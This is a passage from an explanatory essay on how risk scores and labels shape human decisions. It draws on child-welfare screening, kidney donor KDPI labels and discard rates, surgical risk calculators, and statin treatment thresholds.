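De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could do this because they still had the details of the call and the county's records, which contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. By contrast, Vaccaro and Waldo's participants, who failed to correct for a three-point error in defendants' scores, had only a short profile to check the scores against. The type of fault may also have helped, because a false zero matters most for a family with a long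 history, which is easy to notice in the records.

The fault is therefore an imperfect test of how much a number influences people. Errors in a score, like the mistaken kidney scores in transplantation, isolate the number's effect only if they are unrelated to anything else that affects the decision.

Workers investigated 71% of cases with true removal scores of 18 or more after the tool's launch, up from 58% before it. The increase is puzzling because the displayed score can't have caused it if the score made no difference in such cases. The score may have had an effect that went undetected because too few scores were badly wrong. Or workers may have learned from using the tool to take a long history more seriously, even when the displayed score was low.

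### Beliefs, thresholds and time

None of these studies measured perceived risk, so none can show directly that workers' threshold for investigating changed. In the larger Colorado trial, it seems more likely that teams' estimates of risk improved. Teams that had become more cautious should have investigated more families, unless they had also come to believe that the risks were lower. Allegheny County's label is more likely to have made workers cautious, since needing a supervisor's approval makes it harder to leave a family alone. But the label also indicated high risk, so it may have changed workers' estimates too.

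The studies provide little evidence about what happens after the first year or two. In the Colorado trial, the benefit was similar across the first three quarters of the children to enter and absent in the last quarter, possibly because those children had little time to appear in hospital records. In Allegheny County, the rise in investigations of the highest-risk cases lasted until at least December 2017. But an evaluation by the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) found that an early improvement in the accuracy of decisions to investigate seemed to partly fade.

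*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, reports that after agencies adopted such tools, the number of investigations did not rise and the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. It argues that workers under time pressure start to follow the tool by default. This is hard to reconcile with the better targeting in Colorado, though agencies in a national sample may use their tools quite differently from the teams in a closely watched trial.

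As senior workers leave, an agency's decisions could also move closer to its tool's scores, even if no individual worker comes to rely on the scores more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed.

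## Kidney offers and the donor risk index

US kidney transplantation is the best place to look for label effects because its risk score has changed several times, once by mistake, while doctors could still see the same facts about each donor. Researchers who study courts and child protection seldom see similar cases with different scores.

A patient who accepts a kidney takes the risk that it may fail. Declining is also risky, because the patient stays on dialysis, which filters the blood in three long sessions a week, and may die before a better kidney arrives. Stubblefield (2024) reports in *Information Processing* that 5,454 people died in 2022 while waiting for a kidney, out of nearly 90,000 on the list.

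### An hour to decide

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a regional organization ranks the patients on the waiting list by blood type, waiting time, location and other factors. It offers the kidney to a group of patients at the top of the list at the same time. Each patient's transplant team, made up of surgeons and kidney specialists, typically has one hour to answer. If several teams accept, the highest-ranked patient gets the kidney. If none do, the offer goes to the next group. A kidney usually stays usable for up to 48 hours. If nobody takes it in that time, surgeons call it a *discard*.

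The transplant team decides whether to accept a kidney, and patients often don't know about an offer until after the team has declined it. Between 2007 and 2012, there were 229 offers for every organ recovered, and the median patient who dies on the waiting list has had 16 offers turned down. In 2018 and early 2019, teams gave the quality of the organ or donor as their reason for 92.8% of refusals.

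Stubblefield models each offer as a choice between this kidney and the chance of a better one later. In the terms used earlier, the benefit of accepting is what the patient gains by not waiting. A team should therefore accept a riskier kidney for a patient whose health is failing, or who is far down the queue, than for one who can expect another offer soon.

Many teams must refuse a kidney before it is discarded, so small changes in each team's behavior can add up. Suppose 200 teams consider a kidney and each has an independent 1% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each team's chance of accepting drops to 0.8%, the chance of a discard rises to about 20%.

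### From ten facts to a percentile

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, rates each donor with the *Kidney Donor Risk Index* (KDRI). OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2021) sets out the original formula, which used ten facts: age, height, weight, ethnicity, high blood pressure, diabetes, cause of death, hepatitis C, whether the donor's heart had stopped, and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a total, X, and the index is

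KDRI = e^X

The guide works through a 52-year-old donor, 183 cm tall, who had high blood pressure and a creatinine of 1.7 and died of a stroke, and whose heart had stopped before donation:

X = 0.175 (age) − 0.060 (height) + 0.126 (blood pressure) + 0.088 (stroke) + 0.112 (creatinine) + 0.133 (heart stopped) = 0.574

The KDRI is e^0.574, or 1.775. The median donor in 2019 had a KDRI of 1.290, so the estimated failure risk of this donor's kidneys is 1.775/1.290 = 1.38 times the median donor's.

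OPTN then converts the result into a percentile, the *Kidney Donor Profile Index* (KDPI), by comparing the donor with everyone whose kidneys surgeons recovered in the previous calendar year. A ratio of 1.38 gives a KDPI of about 81%, meaning that the estimated risk is higher than for about 81% of those donors. (The guide prints 57% for this example, but its own table puts a ratio of 1.37 at 80%.)

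A KDPI of 81% is easily mistaken for an 81% chance of failure. The guide's figures for transplants from 2009 to 2019 show how different the two are:

| KDPI | Risk relative to median donor | Kidney failed or patient died within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 25.5% |
| 80% | 1.37 | 9.4% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 1.59 | 11.4% | 35.0% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 13.6% | 49.5% |

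The score also predicts only moderately well how long a transplant will last. Given two transplants that lasted different lengths of time, it ranks them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Deceased donor kidneys are discarded at higher rates when labeled as high*, Crannell, Perkins and colleagues (2022) note that the figure is 58% when one kidney comes from the second quarter of the scale and the other from the third. They conclude that a difference of 5 or 10 points means very little.

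OPTN's guide warns against dividing kidneys into good and bad at some cut-off, but OPTN's own policy has a cut-off at a KDPI of 85%. Doctors call kidneys above it "high KDPI". Patients must give extra written consent to receive these kidneys, and OPTN offers them to patients in a different order from other kidneys.

The 85% figure comes from an older label. From late 2002 to late 2014, OPTN classed kidneys as "expanded criteria" if the donor was 60 or over, or was in their fifties and had at least two of three problems: high creatinine, high blood pressure and death from a stroke. About 15% of donors met these criteria, so when the KDPI replaced the old label in December 2014, the riskiest 15% became the new "high" group, although kidney quality doesn't drop suddenly at that point.

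### The score arrives

Transplant teams started seeing the KDPI on March 26, 2012, near the top of each offer, just after the donor's age. They already received all the information used to calculate the score, and it came with no recommendation.

*Discard of Kidneys at the Margin* (Bae, Massie and Segev, 2015) compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The overall discard rate hardly changed, going from 18.1% to 18.4%, but it changed more among kidneys whose new score conflicted with their old label. Discards rose from 46.2% to 50.7% among standard-criteria kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, and fell from 23.2% to 19.1% among expanded-criteria kidneys with a KDPI of 75% or less.

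These changes involve roughly 28 extra discards and 37 fewer, which is consistent with the flat total. The evidence for both changes is weak, because the fall could be due to chance and the rise is statistically reliable only after adjusting for other differences between the two periods.

The rise was small, but if it was real, the number itself probably caused it. The old label still determined who had to sign a consent form until late 2014, so standard kidneys with a high KDPI were given an alarming number but required no new paperwork.

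Stubblefield studied individual decisions in a dataset of 28 million offers. After the KDPI appeared, teams became more likely to accept low-KDPI kidneys relative to high-KDPI ones, and high-KDPI kidneys took more offers to place. Yet discards of high-KDPI kidneys did not rise relative to discards of other kidneys. Apparently, teams further down the list still accepted most of the kidneys that the first teams now refused.

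The score probably changed teams' beliefs about how likely a kidney was to fail. Before 2012, doctors had to guess how to weigh five years of donor age against a history of high blood pressure, and the KDPI combined the two. But nobody asked the teams how likely they thought each kidney was to fail, so the score may also have changed how much risk they would accept.

### A mistake in the displayed scores

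Stewart and colleagues (2017, discussed by Crannell and colleagues) studied what happened when a calculation error raised the KDPI displayed with kidney offers. The error didn't change the donors' actual health, and transplant teams could still see their medical details.

Kidneys that the error pushed across the 85% line were discarded significantly more often. Acceptance did not change for kidneys whose displayed scores rose but stayed below the line. With those kidneys, the transplant teams resembled the Allegheny County workers who could check a faulty score against the family's records.

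The two groups of kidneys also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that only the label matters. A kidney that went from 20% to 35% was attractive both before and during the error. Kidneys that crossed the line had true scores closer to 85%, where many teams were already undecided, and a higher number might have changed some of their decisions even without a cut-off. Crossing the line could also have triggered the consent rule, if the software applied the rule to the displayed score.

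### Kidneys with the same risk

OPTN recalculates the percentiles every year, so the KDRI at the 85th percentile changes. It ranged from 1.768 to 1.888 across the tables for 2012 to 2020. Crannell and colleagues used these changes to compare kidneys with the same estimated risk but different labels. A KDRI between 1.785 and 1.849 counted as high by their tables for 2015–2017 but not by those for 2018–2020.

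Of the 1,186 such kidneys in the earlier years, 44.9% were discarded, compared with 39.1% of 1,666 in the later years. The average KDRI in the two groups was almost identical. *Identical Kidneys Are Discarded at Higher Rates When Labeled as High KDPI*, a conference abstract of the same work, makes a cruder comparison. It reports discard rates of 36.2% for kidneys with a KDPI of 81–85% and 45.1% for those at 86–90%. Some of that 8.9-point gap reflects real differences in quality, which is why holding risk fixed is important.

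Crannell and colleagues acknowledge that a change in attitudes between the two periods could explain the result, but they found no time trend in the use of kidneys scoring 81–90%. The national trend also makes this explanation less likely. Oki, Ray and colleagues (2026) report in *Early evaluation of temporal trends in discard of deceased donor kidneys* that the discard rate rose from around 18–20% in the 2000s to 25–28% by 2022–2023.

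Because doctors can now cure hepatitis C, the old KDRI overstated the risk of kidneys from infected donors. These donors made up 4.2% of the earlier group and 9.5% of the later one, so the later kidneys were probably a little better than their scores indicated. But even if the discard rate for such kidneys fell from 70% to 30%, this would explain only about 2 of the 5.8 points.

Crannell and colleagues may also have the dates wrong. The median KDRI they list for 2019 is exactly the one OPTN gives for 2019 donors, which OPTN would first have used to score kidneys in 2020. If they matched each year's table to kidneys from that same year, some kidneys they count as unlabeled in 2018 and 2019 actually had the high label. These errors would normally make any effect of the label look smaller than it is.

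Crannell and colleagues also report a regression in which donors at 86% had significantly fewer kidneys transplanted than donors at 85%, a difference of 0.09 kidneys per donor. The drop from 86% to 87% was just as large, at about 0.10, although no rule changes there. This weakens the evidence that the rule change between 85% and 86% caused the first drop.

### The consent rule

The most careful estimate comes from Bae and Clemens (2026) in *Diagnostic Thresholds, Written Consent Requirements, and the Utilization of Scarce Organs*. They used records of every US organ donor and transplant recipient to compare otherwise indistinguishable kidneys on either side of a cut-off. Discard rates differed by 2.6 percentage points at the KDPI cut-off, and by 4.0 and 5.4 points at the age cut-offs of the older expanded-criteria label.

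Bae and Clemens find that the written consent requirement explains most of the extra discards of high-KDPI kidneys. The requirement substantially reduced the number of patients who were offered a kidney before it was discarded. In the earlier example, 200 teams each had a 1% chance of accepting. If 80 of the patients have not signed the form, only 120 offers remain, and the chance that nobody accepts rises from 13% to 30% (0.99¹²⁰), even though the remaining teams judge the kidney as before.

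Some patients who don't sign may have decided to wait, but others may not have understood the question. Crannell and colleagues cite interviews in which patients were often unsure what the KDPI meant or whether they had agreed to a high-KDPI kidney, and could not explain how a transplant would help them live longer. They also cite research finding no survival benefit from declining such a kidney and staying on the waiting list.

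The main comparisons differ in how many things changed at once:

| Comparison | Number | Above the 85% line | Consent rule | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kidneys newly scored above 85%, 2012 | First displayed | Yes | No change | 46.2% to 50.7% |
| Display error, line not crossed | Higher | No change | No change | No change in acceptance |
| Display error, line crossed | Higher | Yes | Probably applied | Significantly higher |
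| Same KDRI, different years | A few points higher | Yes | Applied | 39.1% to 44.9% |
| Either side of the cut-off | Almost the same | Yes | Applied | 2.6 points higher |

Only the last of these comparisons comes close to removing the effect of the number. If the consent rule explains more than half of the 2.6 points, the label and anything else that changes at the line account for less than 1.3 points. That is much smaller than the 5.8-point difference Crannell and colleagues attribute to labeling.

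The display error doesn't show how much the number matters by itself, because kidneys that crossed the cutoff got a higher number, a label and probably a consent form at the same time. Only the 2012 comparison suggests that the number has an effect without the consent rule, and it is the least certain of the five.

A label could also affect decisions by changing which tests people order. Bae and Clemens found that biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a small sample of the kidney, became much more common at the old label's age cut-offs. A biopsy can reveal a real defect, but it also gives hesitant teams another reason to refuse. But at the KDPI cut-off, Crannell and colleagues found that teams had biopsy results for about 86% of kidneys, with or without the high label. Among biopsied kidneys, teams discarded 47.0% of those with the label and 40.1% of those without it. There was no such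 gap among kidneys without a biopsy, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. Perhaps teams read an ambiguous biopsy more harshly when the kidney already has a bad label.

Fear of blame is another possible explanation. Regulators assess transplant programs by their patients' outcomes, and accepting a high-KDPI kidney that later fails might look careless. Snyder (2016) found no evidence that programs accepting more of these kidneys were more likely to receive a poor evaluation. But a team that expects to be penalized for a failure will set a lower limit on the KDPI it accepts, even if that expectation is wrong.

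Oversight rules also use the cut-off. In *Association between changes in Membership and Professional Standards*, Thompson, Israni and Snyder describe a March 2017 rule meant to increase the use of kidneys at 85% or above in patients with poor expected survival. Such a rule could make the high label slightly less off-putting to the teams it covers, so the measured difference at the cut-off may combine several opposing effects.

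### Percentiles and absolute risk

The yearly recalculation that helped Crannell and colleagues also makes the KDPI hard to interpret over time. The 52-year-old donor with a KDRI of 1.775 has a KDPI of 86% measured against donors from 2016, when the 85% line was at 1.768, so a patient would need to sign the extra form. Measured against donors from 2019, the same donor has a KDPI of about 81%, and the patient would not need to sign the form. Crannell and colleagues calculate that a kidney scoring 85% by the 2020 table would have scored 89% by the 2014 table.

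The percentile fell because the comparison group got riskier. The KDRI at the 85% line rose about 7%, from 1.768 in the 2016 table to 1.888 in the 2020 table. A team that kept its limit at 85% would end up accepting kidneys with 7% more estimated risk without deciding to, and a record of the displayed percentiles would not reveal the change.

This differs from normalization because the display never shows the team an increase they could get used to, but the practical result can be the same.

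The drift was larger for the riskiest kidneys. OPTN (2024) reported to its kidney committee that the KDRI at the 95th percentile rose from 2.18 in 2015 to 2.39 in 2023. It then dropped to 2.23 in the new tables for October 2024 because OPTN had changed the formula. Both the 2.39 and the 2.23 describe donors from 2023, so the drop does not reflect healthier donors.

KDRI is also an imperfect measure of absolute risk, because it compares donors with one another and its original formula is based on transplants performed between 1995 and 2005. If surgery and drugs improve, a kidney with a higher KDRI might last as long as a lower-scoring kidney did a decade earlier. A team that wants to know a patient's risk needs something like the table of failure rates above, kept up to date.

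In *Transplant surgeons already account for inaccuracies in the Kidney Donor Profile Index*, Guan, Ashlagi and Melcher (2024) argue that a percentile suits national allocation, but that the decision to accept an organ should rest on absolute information. Ranks help decide who gets the better of two kidneys, but they are less useful for deciding whether a kidney is good enough, because some kidneys will always rank at the bottom, even in a year when all are excellent.

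The coding assistant described earlier would have the same problem if it displayed "riskier than 85% of last year's commands" instead of "7% chance of harm". If every command became twice as dangerous, the percentiles would rise, then return to their earlier values after the next annual update.

### The 2024 formula change

On October 31, 2024, OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from the formula. The old formula multiplied the estimated risk by e^0.179, or about 1.20, if the donor was Black, and by e^0.240, or about 1.27, if the donor had hepatitis C. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) explains that race is a poor proxy for genetic variation and that, with modern treatment, kidneys from donors with hepatitis C do about as well as others. *Updating the kidney donor risk index* (Miller, 2025) describes how researchers recalculated the remaining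 weights using transplants from 2018 to 2021.

The median KDPI of Black donors fell from 69% in the six months before the change to 58% in the six months after, and the median for donors with hepatitis C fell from 68% to 57%. Because percentiles are relative, other donors' scores rose, with the median for white donors going from 57% to 64%.

Booker's figures for the share of recovered kidneys that nobody used look contradictory at first:

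| KDPI | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 21–34% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| 35–85% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| 86–100% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| All kidneys | 28.9% | 28.7% |

The share of kidneys that went unused fell in three of the four bands and rose in none, but the overall rate hardly moved. This can happen when kidneys change bands. For example, if a kidney with a 50% chance of going unused moves from the 35–85% band, which averages about 26%, to the top band, which averages about 70%, the average falls in both bands even though no team has changed its behavior. If the share of kidneys in each band had stayed the same, the lower rates would have brought the overall rate down to about 26.7%. Anyone who judged the policy by the bands alone would have credited it with an improvement that didn't happen.

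In Booker's study, the share of unused kidneys dropped from 31.5% to 29.0% for Black donors but rose from 28.5% to 31.0% for donors with hepatitis C, the two groups whose scores fell. Both changes could be due to chance. Oki and colleagues, using a slightly longer period before the scores changed, also found no significant difference in discards, overall or for either group.

The first full year looks better. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, report the share of kidneys that surgeons transplanted:

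| Donors | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66.9% | 71.5% | +4.6 points |
| Not Black | 70.1% | 72.1% | +2.0 points |
| Hepatitis C | 70.3% | 72.5% | +2.2 points |
| No hepatitis C | 69.6% | 72.0% | +2.4 points |

Kidney use increased for all donor groups, including those whose scores tended to rise, so something besides the formula probably affected it. He and colleagues mention other regulatory changes during the same period. A rough difference-in-differences comparison shows a gain in use of 2.6 points for Black donors and none for donors with hepatitis C, even though the new formula lowered both groups' median scores by 11 points.

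Surgeons may already have been correcting for the old scores. Guan and colleagues found that from 2018 to 2023, when the formula still penalized hepatitis C, 20.5% of infected donors' kidneys in the 35–85% band went unused, compared with 23.3% of other kidneys in that band. Before 2018, the rate for infected donors was 45.7%. In the same band, 18.0% of kidneys from Black donors went unused from 2015 to 2023, compared with 23.8% of the rest. Teams that had stopped believing the penalty had little reason to change their decisions when OPTN removed it.

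The formula change is also a poor test of the label's effect. Among donors after the change, about 13% of Black donors and 18% of donors with hepatitis C were below the 85% line under the new formula but would have been above it under the old one. If crossing the line changes the chance of a discard by 2.6 percentage points, as Bae and Clemens estimate, the discard rate for each group should have fallen by less than half a percentage point. That effect is too small to detect in either Booker's data or the first year's results.

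The change also could not have reduced total discards much by removing labels, because lowering some donors' ranks raises others'. In Booker's comparison of the two formulas, 341 donors dropped below the cutoff and 361 rose above it.

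## Risk calculators in surgery and heart-disease prevention

Surgeons planning operations other than kidney transplants usually have to look up a risk figure themselves, whereas every kidney offer comes with a score. They enter information such as the patient's illnesses and the planned procedure into a *risk calculator*, which returns the probability of death or serious complications. The calculator normally gives only this estimate, much like "7% chance of harm", and doesn't advise for or against surgery.

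Doctors also calculate a percentage risk when deciding whether to prescribe drugs that prevent heart attacks. Here, official guidelines state the percentage at which to act, so anyone can see when that threshold changes and read the reasons.

### Better estimates, same advice

In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues (2016) gave a national sample of surgeons detailed descriptions of four patients for whom the best treatment was uncertain. Of these surgeons, 384 read only the descriptions, and 395 also saw figures from a risk calculator. All of them estimated the chance of serious complications or death from an operation, then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend operating.

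| Patient's condition | Calculator's figure | Average estimate, calculator not shown | Average estimate, calculator shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischemia (poor blood supply to the intestine) | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

Surgeons who saw the calculator gave lower risk estimates for all four patients. For mesenteric ischemia and appendicitis, their average was slightly more than halfway from the control group's average to the calculator's figure. For bleeding, it was a little over a third of the way. Sacks and colleagues call these estimates more accurate, meaning that they were closer to the calculator's figure, not to patients' actual outcomes.

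The surgeons also disagreed less. The standard deviation of their estimates fell from 21.8 to 15.2 points for the patient with appendicitis, and fell for the other three patients too. A similar drop in disagreement could explain why detention rose more steeply with risk in Green and Chen's bail experiment.

Since the operations now seemed safer, surgeons with a fixed acceptance threshold should have been more willing to recommend them. But the average rating was 3.7 in both groups. Each group had almost 400 surgeons, so even a quarter-point difference would have been easy to detect. However, the ratings were averaged over four patients, so a rise for one could have offset a fall for another.

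This looks like the loan experiment, where perceived risk fell but the rejection rate did not change. However, a surgeon has to compare the risk of operating with the risk of not operating. If a surgeon thinks a patient with mesenteric ischemia has an 80% chance of death or serious complications without surgery, operating is the better choice whether its risk is 65% or 44%. The surgeon can therefore revise the estimate of surgical risk substantially without changing the advice. Sacks and colleagues tried to avoid such one-sided cases by choosing patients whose best treatment was uncertain, but surgeons can disagree about a case even when each feels sure of the answer.

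The calculator may also have made the patients seem healthier overall. If a surgeon lowers the estimated risk of operating from 65% to 44% and of waiting from 80% to 59%, the case for surgery is as strong as before, because the gap is still 15 percentage points.

### Urologists with figures for both options

In a later experiment, Hung-Jui Tan, a urologist at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues tested whether better risk information would reduce the large differences in how surgeons treat similar cancers. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes how they presented six cases of prostate, kidney or bladder cancer to 333 urologists in 2022. Of the urologists, 118 saw only the case descriptions, 111 also saw numerical risk estimates, and 104 saw a visual display that a panel of urologists had helped to design. The risk information covered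 life expectancy, complications, and the outlook both with and without treatment.

Urologists' support for surgery ranged from 19.2% for one of the prostate patients to 68.8% for one of the bladder patients, so opinions had plenty of room to change. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly for any patient. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since the margin of error for comparing two groups this size is about 13 percentage points.

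The information did change the urologists' beliefs. *Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023), which reports on the same participants, found that both formats brought their risk estimates closer together, especially for death from causes other than the cancer. The visual display had little more effect than the numbers alone.

The information also affected what urologists wanted to do before operating. Depending on the patient, the groups differed in how often they chose extra preoperative care or asked for checks of the heart and lungs. A surgeon worried about complications can prepare the patient to make the operation safer, rather than simply accept the risk or refuse to operate. Similarly, a programmer who sees "7% chance of harm" could back up the database before running the command, a precaution that a count of acceptances alone would miss.

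### Gist

In an interview with UroToday (2023), Tan said the results confirmed how much surgeons rely on intuition, experience and habit. Consistent with this, an earlier national survey, *Use and Usefulness of Risk Prediction Tools in Urologic Surgery*, reports that only 30.4% of urologists used such tools routinely, and 47.0% generally trusted their own assessment more than the tool's. The researchers interviewed 25 of the participants, who described using rough approximations of risk and benefit instead of numbers.

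Psychologists call this kind of approximation *gist*. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people who read a number remember both the exact figure and its basic meaning, and mostly decide using the meaning. For example, a drug that cuts pain by 30% might take a patient from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. That difference is important if the patient finds 7 unbearable and 4.9 bearable, but it may not seem worth the side effects if both are bearable. According to the theory, people also rely more on gist as they gain experience in a field.

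Gist could explain why the surgeons' advice stayed the same. An appendix operation with a 24% risk and one with a 13% risk may both count as "fairly safe", and 65% and 44% may both count as "very dangerous, but the patient needs it". If so, each surgeon has something like private cut-offs, and a calculator changes the advice only when it moves the patient's estimated risk across one.

This explanation fits almost any case in which a number doesn't change a decision. Surgeons who follow their training or their hospital's custom would produce the same results. To test the theory, researchers have to measure gist separately from numerical estimates. Tan's group addressed this in *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, which examines how risk data affect surgeons' gist of cancer surgery and its alternatives. A more demanding test would use patients for whom the calculator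 contradicts the gist, such as those facing an operation that most surgeons consider dangerous but the calculator gives a 2% risk. If gist controls the decision, advice should change sharply for those patients but hardly at all for patients who stay within one category.

In the survey, urologists with more years in practice used and trusted the tools less. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, but people's tendency to prefer the methods they learned in training would also produce it.

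### Specialists deciding when to stop scanning

Some cysts in the pancreas can turn into cancer, so doctors scan patients regularly to check for changes. Most low-risk cysts never become dangerous, but a doctor who stops the scans accepts a small risk of missing one that does.

*Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026) presented 72 clinicians with three patients who had low-risk cysts. The clinicians were specialists from two research consortia, according to the trial's entry in a database run by the software company Veeva. The 37 who saw a calculator's figures did not differ significantly from the other 35 in how likely they thought the cysts were to progress or in whether they would continue scanning.

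With so few participants, the margin of error for the decisions is about 23 percentage points, so the calculator could have had a sizable effect in either direction. The published percentages for one patient, 66% and 34%, aren't evidence of such an effect, because they can't be the proportions in each group who wanted to continue. A gap that large between groups of 35 and 37 people would be statistically significant, but the trial's reported p-value is 0.31.

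Unlike the surgeons, these specialists also did not change their risk estimates, perhaps because they had less to correct. Their average estimates were between 4% and 14%, whereas the surgeons' estimate for mesenteric ischemia was 40 percentage points above the calculator's figure.

Clinicians in the trial also said how high or low the risk of cancer would have to be for them to change their recommendation, a threshold that studies in this field rarely ask for. The median answer was 8% or 9% for each patient, but the middle half of the answers ran from 2% to 13% for one patient and from 3% to 20% for another. Even if all these clinicians believed that a patient had a 7% risk, they would be divided over whether to keep scanning.

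Fogliato and colleagues' experiment showed that stated thresholds are only a rough guide to behavior, but this much variation helps explain why a calculator can make people's beliefs more similar without reducing the variation in their decisions.

### What surgeons use the number for

For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (2025), Rosen, Bader and colleagues interviewed 20 surgeons who perform emergency operations in one health system. Many said they didn't need a calculator to decide. One who already knew an operation was dangerous asked, "if the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" Others avoided looking because a high number only made them feel worse about an operation they had to do anyway.

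The surgeons found the number more useful for persuading patients. One used calculators to talk people out of surgery, such as an 84-year-old whose hernia was unlikely to cause trouble. Another would look up the risk for a patient who needed an operation, expecting the result to help make the case for it. A third said that anyone who wants to "stack the deck against surgery" can do it with a calculator.

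Tan gave a similar answer when UroToday's interviewer asked whether calculators help surgeons make a decision or justify it to the patient. He said that at present they probably help more with justifying it. Sino Esthappan's interviews suggested that judges use risk scores in much the same way.

If surgeons look up a risk estimate mainly when they expect it to support their decision, hospital records will show operations going ahead after low estimates and not after high ones, even if no estimate ever changed a surgeon's mind. This can mislead researchers, though the randomized experiments avoid the problem. The habit also means that patients may see a biased selection of estimates, even though each one is correct.

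Some surgeons wanted a record in case something went wrong. One described entering the calculator's result in the patient's chart to show that they had discussed the risk. If a patient has seen a 20% risk of complications and agreed to the operation, the surgeon can say that the patient accepted that risk. This protection from blame differs from the kind that a recommendation may have given Kentucky's judges. It could make surgeons willing to accept higher risks, although Sacks and colleagues found no increase in recommendations to operate. Their participants had no real patient who might sue, so the experiment was a poor test of this possibility.

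Numbers can also prevent misunderstandings. One surgeon pointed out that "high risk" might mean 10% to the doctor and 80% to the patient. Some surgeons noticed treatable problems while filling in a calculator, because they had to look closely at the patient's laboratory results. That may be partly why Tan's urologists changed their preparations for surgery.

All of this is what surgeons told a colleague they already knew. Rosen and colleagues did not watch them use calculators with patients.

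### A threshold set by committee

Statins are drugs that lower LDL cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For people who have never had either, doctors usually start by calculating their ten-year risk of having one. Guidelines set a *treatment threshold*, the risk at or above which doctors should offer or consider a statin.

People who go without a statin accept their risk of heart disease. A committee that lowers the treatment threshold from 20% to 10% tightens the limit on that risk, because it no longer accepts leaving a 15% risk untreated. But it also accepts the same side effects for a smaller benefit, since someone with a 10% risk has half as much to gain from a statin as someone with a 20% risk.

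The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for Britain's National Health Service, says it first covered statins for healthy people in 2006. By early 2014 its threshold for recommending them was a ten-year risk of 20%. That February it proposed lowering the threshold to 10%, and it adopted the change in July.

NICE gave two reasons, as The Star's *UK cost agency urges far wider use of statin drugs* (2014) reported. There was better evidence that statins worked, and competition from generic versions had made many of them cheaper. A simple calculation shows why price matters to a health service with a limited budget. Suppose that ten years of treatment costs £400 per person, that statins prevent 40% of heart attacks and strokes, and that the service will pay up to £5,000 to prevent one. Leaving side effects out, treatment is worth its cost above a risk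 of

p* = 400 / (0.4 × 5,000) = 20%

If the price halves to £200, the threshold also halves, to 10%, even though people's risks are the same and they are no more worried about heart attacks.

Some doctors objected, and the British Medical Association questioned the evidence for treating people at 10% risk. Anthony Wierzbicki, who chaired the guidelines group, told the doctors' magazine Pulse that the association's concerns were baseless. NICE said it did not expect everyone above 10% to take a statin, because patients should weigh the benefits and risks for themselves.

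A researcher studying prescriptions above and below the old 20% threshold wrote on the statistics blog gianlubaio (2014) that data from clinical practice showed family doctors had not followed the threshold strictly. So a change in the official threshold doesn't tell us how far doctors' own thresholds moved.

NICE revised its advice on statins again in May 2023. It kept the 10% threshold but let doctors consider a statin below it if the patient wants one or the calculation may understate the risk. Pulse had described this change when it was a draft. NICE estimated that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk took a statin for ten years, about 20 of the 50 who would otherwise develop heart disease or have a stroke would avoid it, a reduction of roughly 40%. NICE's 2025 quality standard, *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, also includes the 10% level.

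### How a US panel arrived at 3%

The *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026), in force in the US since March 2026, sets a much lower starting point. It says doctors should begin to consider a statin at a ten-year risk of 3%, and explains how the panel chose that level.

The panel compared the drug's main benefit with its most common serious side effect, new cases of diabetes. The number of people who must take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke is

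number needed to treat = 1 / (ten-year risk × share of events prevented)

A moderate dose prevents about 35% of heart attacks and strokes. At a risk of 3%, doctors must therefore treat about 95 people, or 1/(0.03 × 0.35), to prevent one. The panel found that treating about the same number causes one case of diabetes. Above 3%, a moderate dose prevents more than one heart attack or stroke for each case of diabetes it causes. A high dose prevents about 45% of heart attacks and strokes but causes diabetes more often, so the two numbers are equal at a higher risk, about 7%.

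This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold approach, simplified by counting events on each side, which treats a heart attack and a case of diabetes as equally bad. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not equally bad, and add that people who develop diabetes on statins were nearly always close to a diagnosis already. If a heart attack or stroke counts as twice as bad as diabetes, the break-even risk for a moderate dose falls from 3% to 1.5%. It rises again if patients also dislike taking a pill every day.

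The panel that wrote the 2013 guideline also saw a net benefit at 3%, but chose 5% because it suspected that the calculator used at the time overstated people's risk. EBSCO, which provides reference material for doctors, notes that the 2026 thresholds rest mainly on a large meta-analysis rather than new trials.

### A new calculator with lower numbers

The earlier calculator, the *pooled cohort equations*, overstated the risk for many people. The 2026 guideline replaced it with the PREVENT equations, which researchers developed using data on about 3.3 million US adults and checked on another 3.3 million. PREVENT typically gives the same person a risk 40–50% lower than the earlier calculator did. The two calculators rank people by risk about equally well, but PREVENT's percentages are much closer to how often heart attacks and strokes occur.

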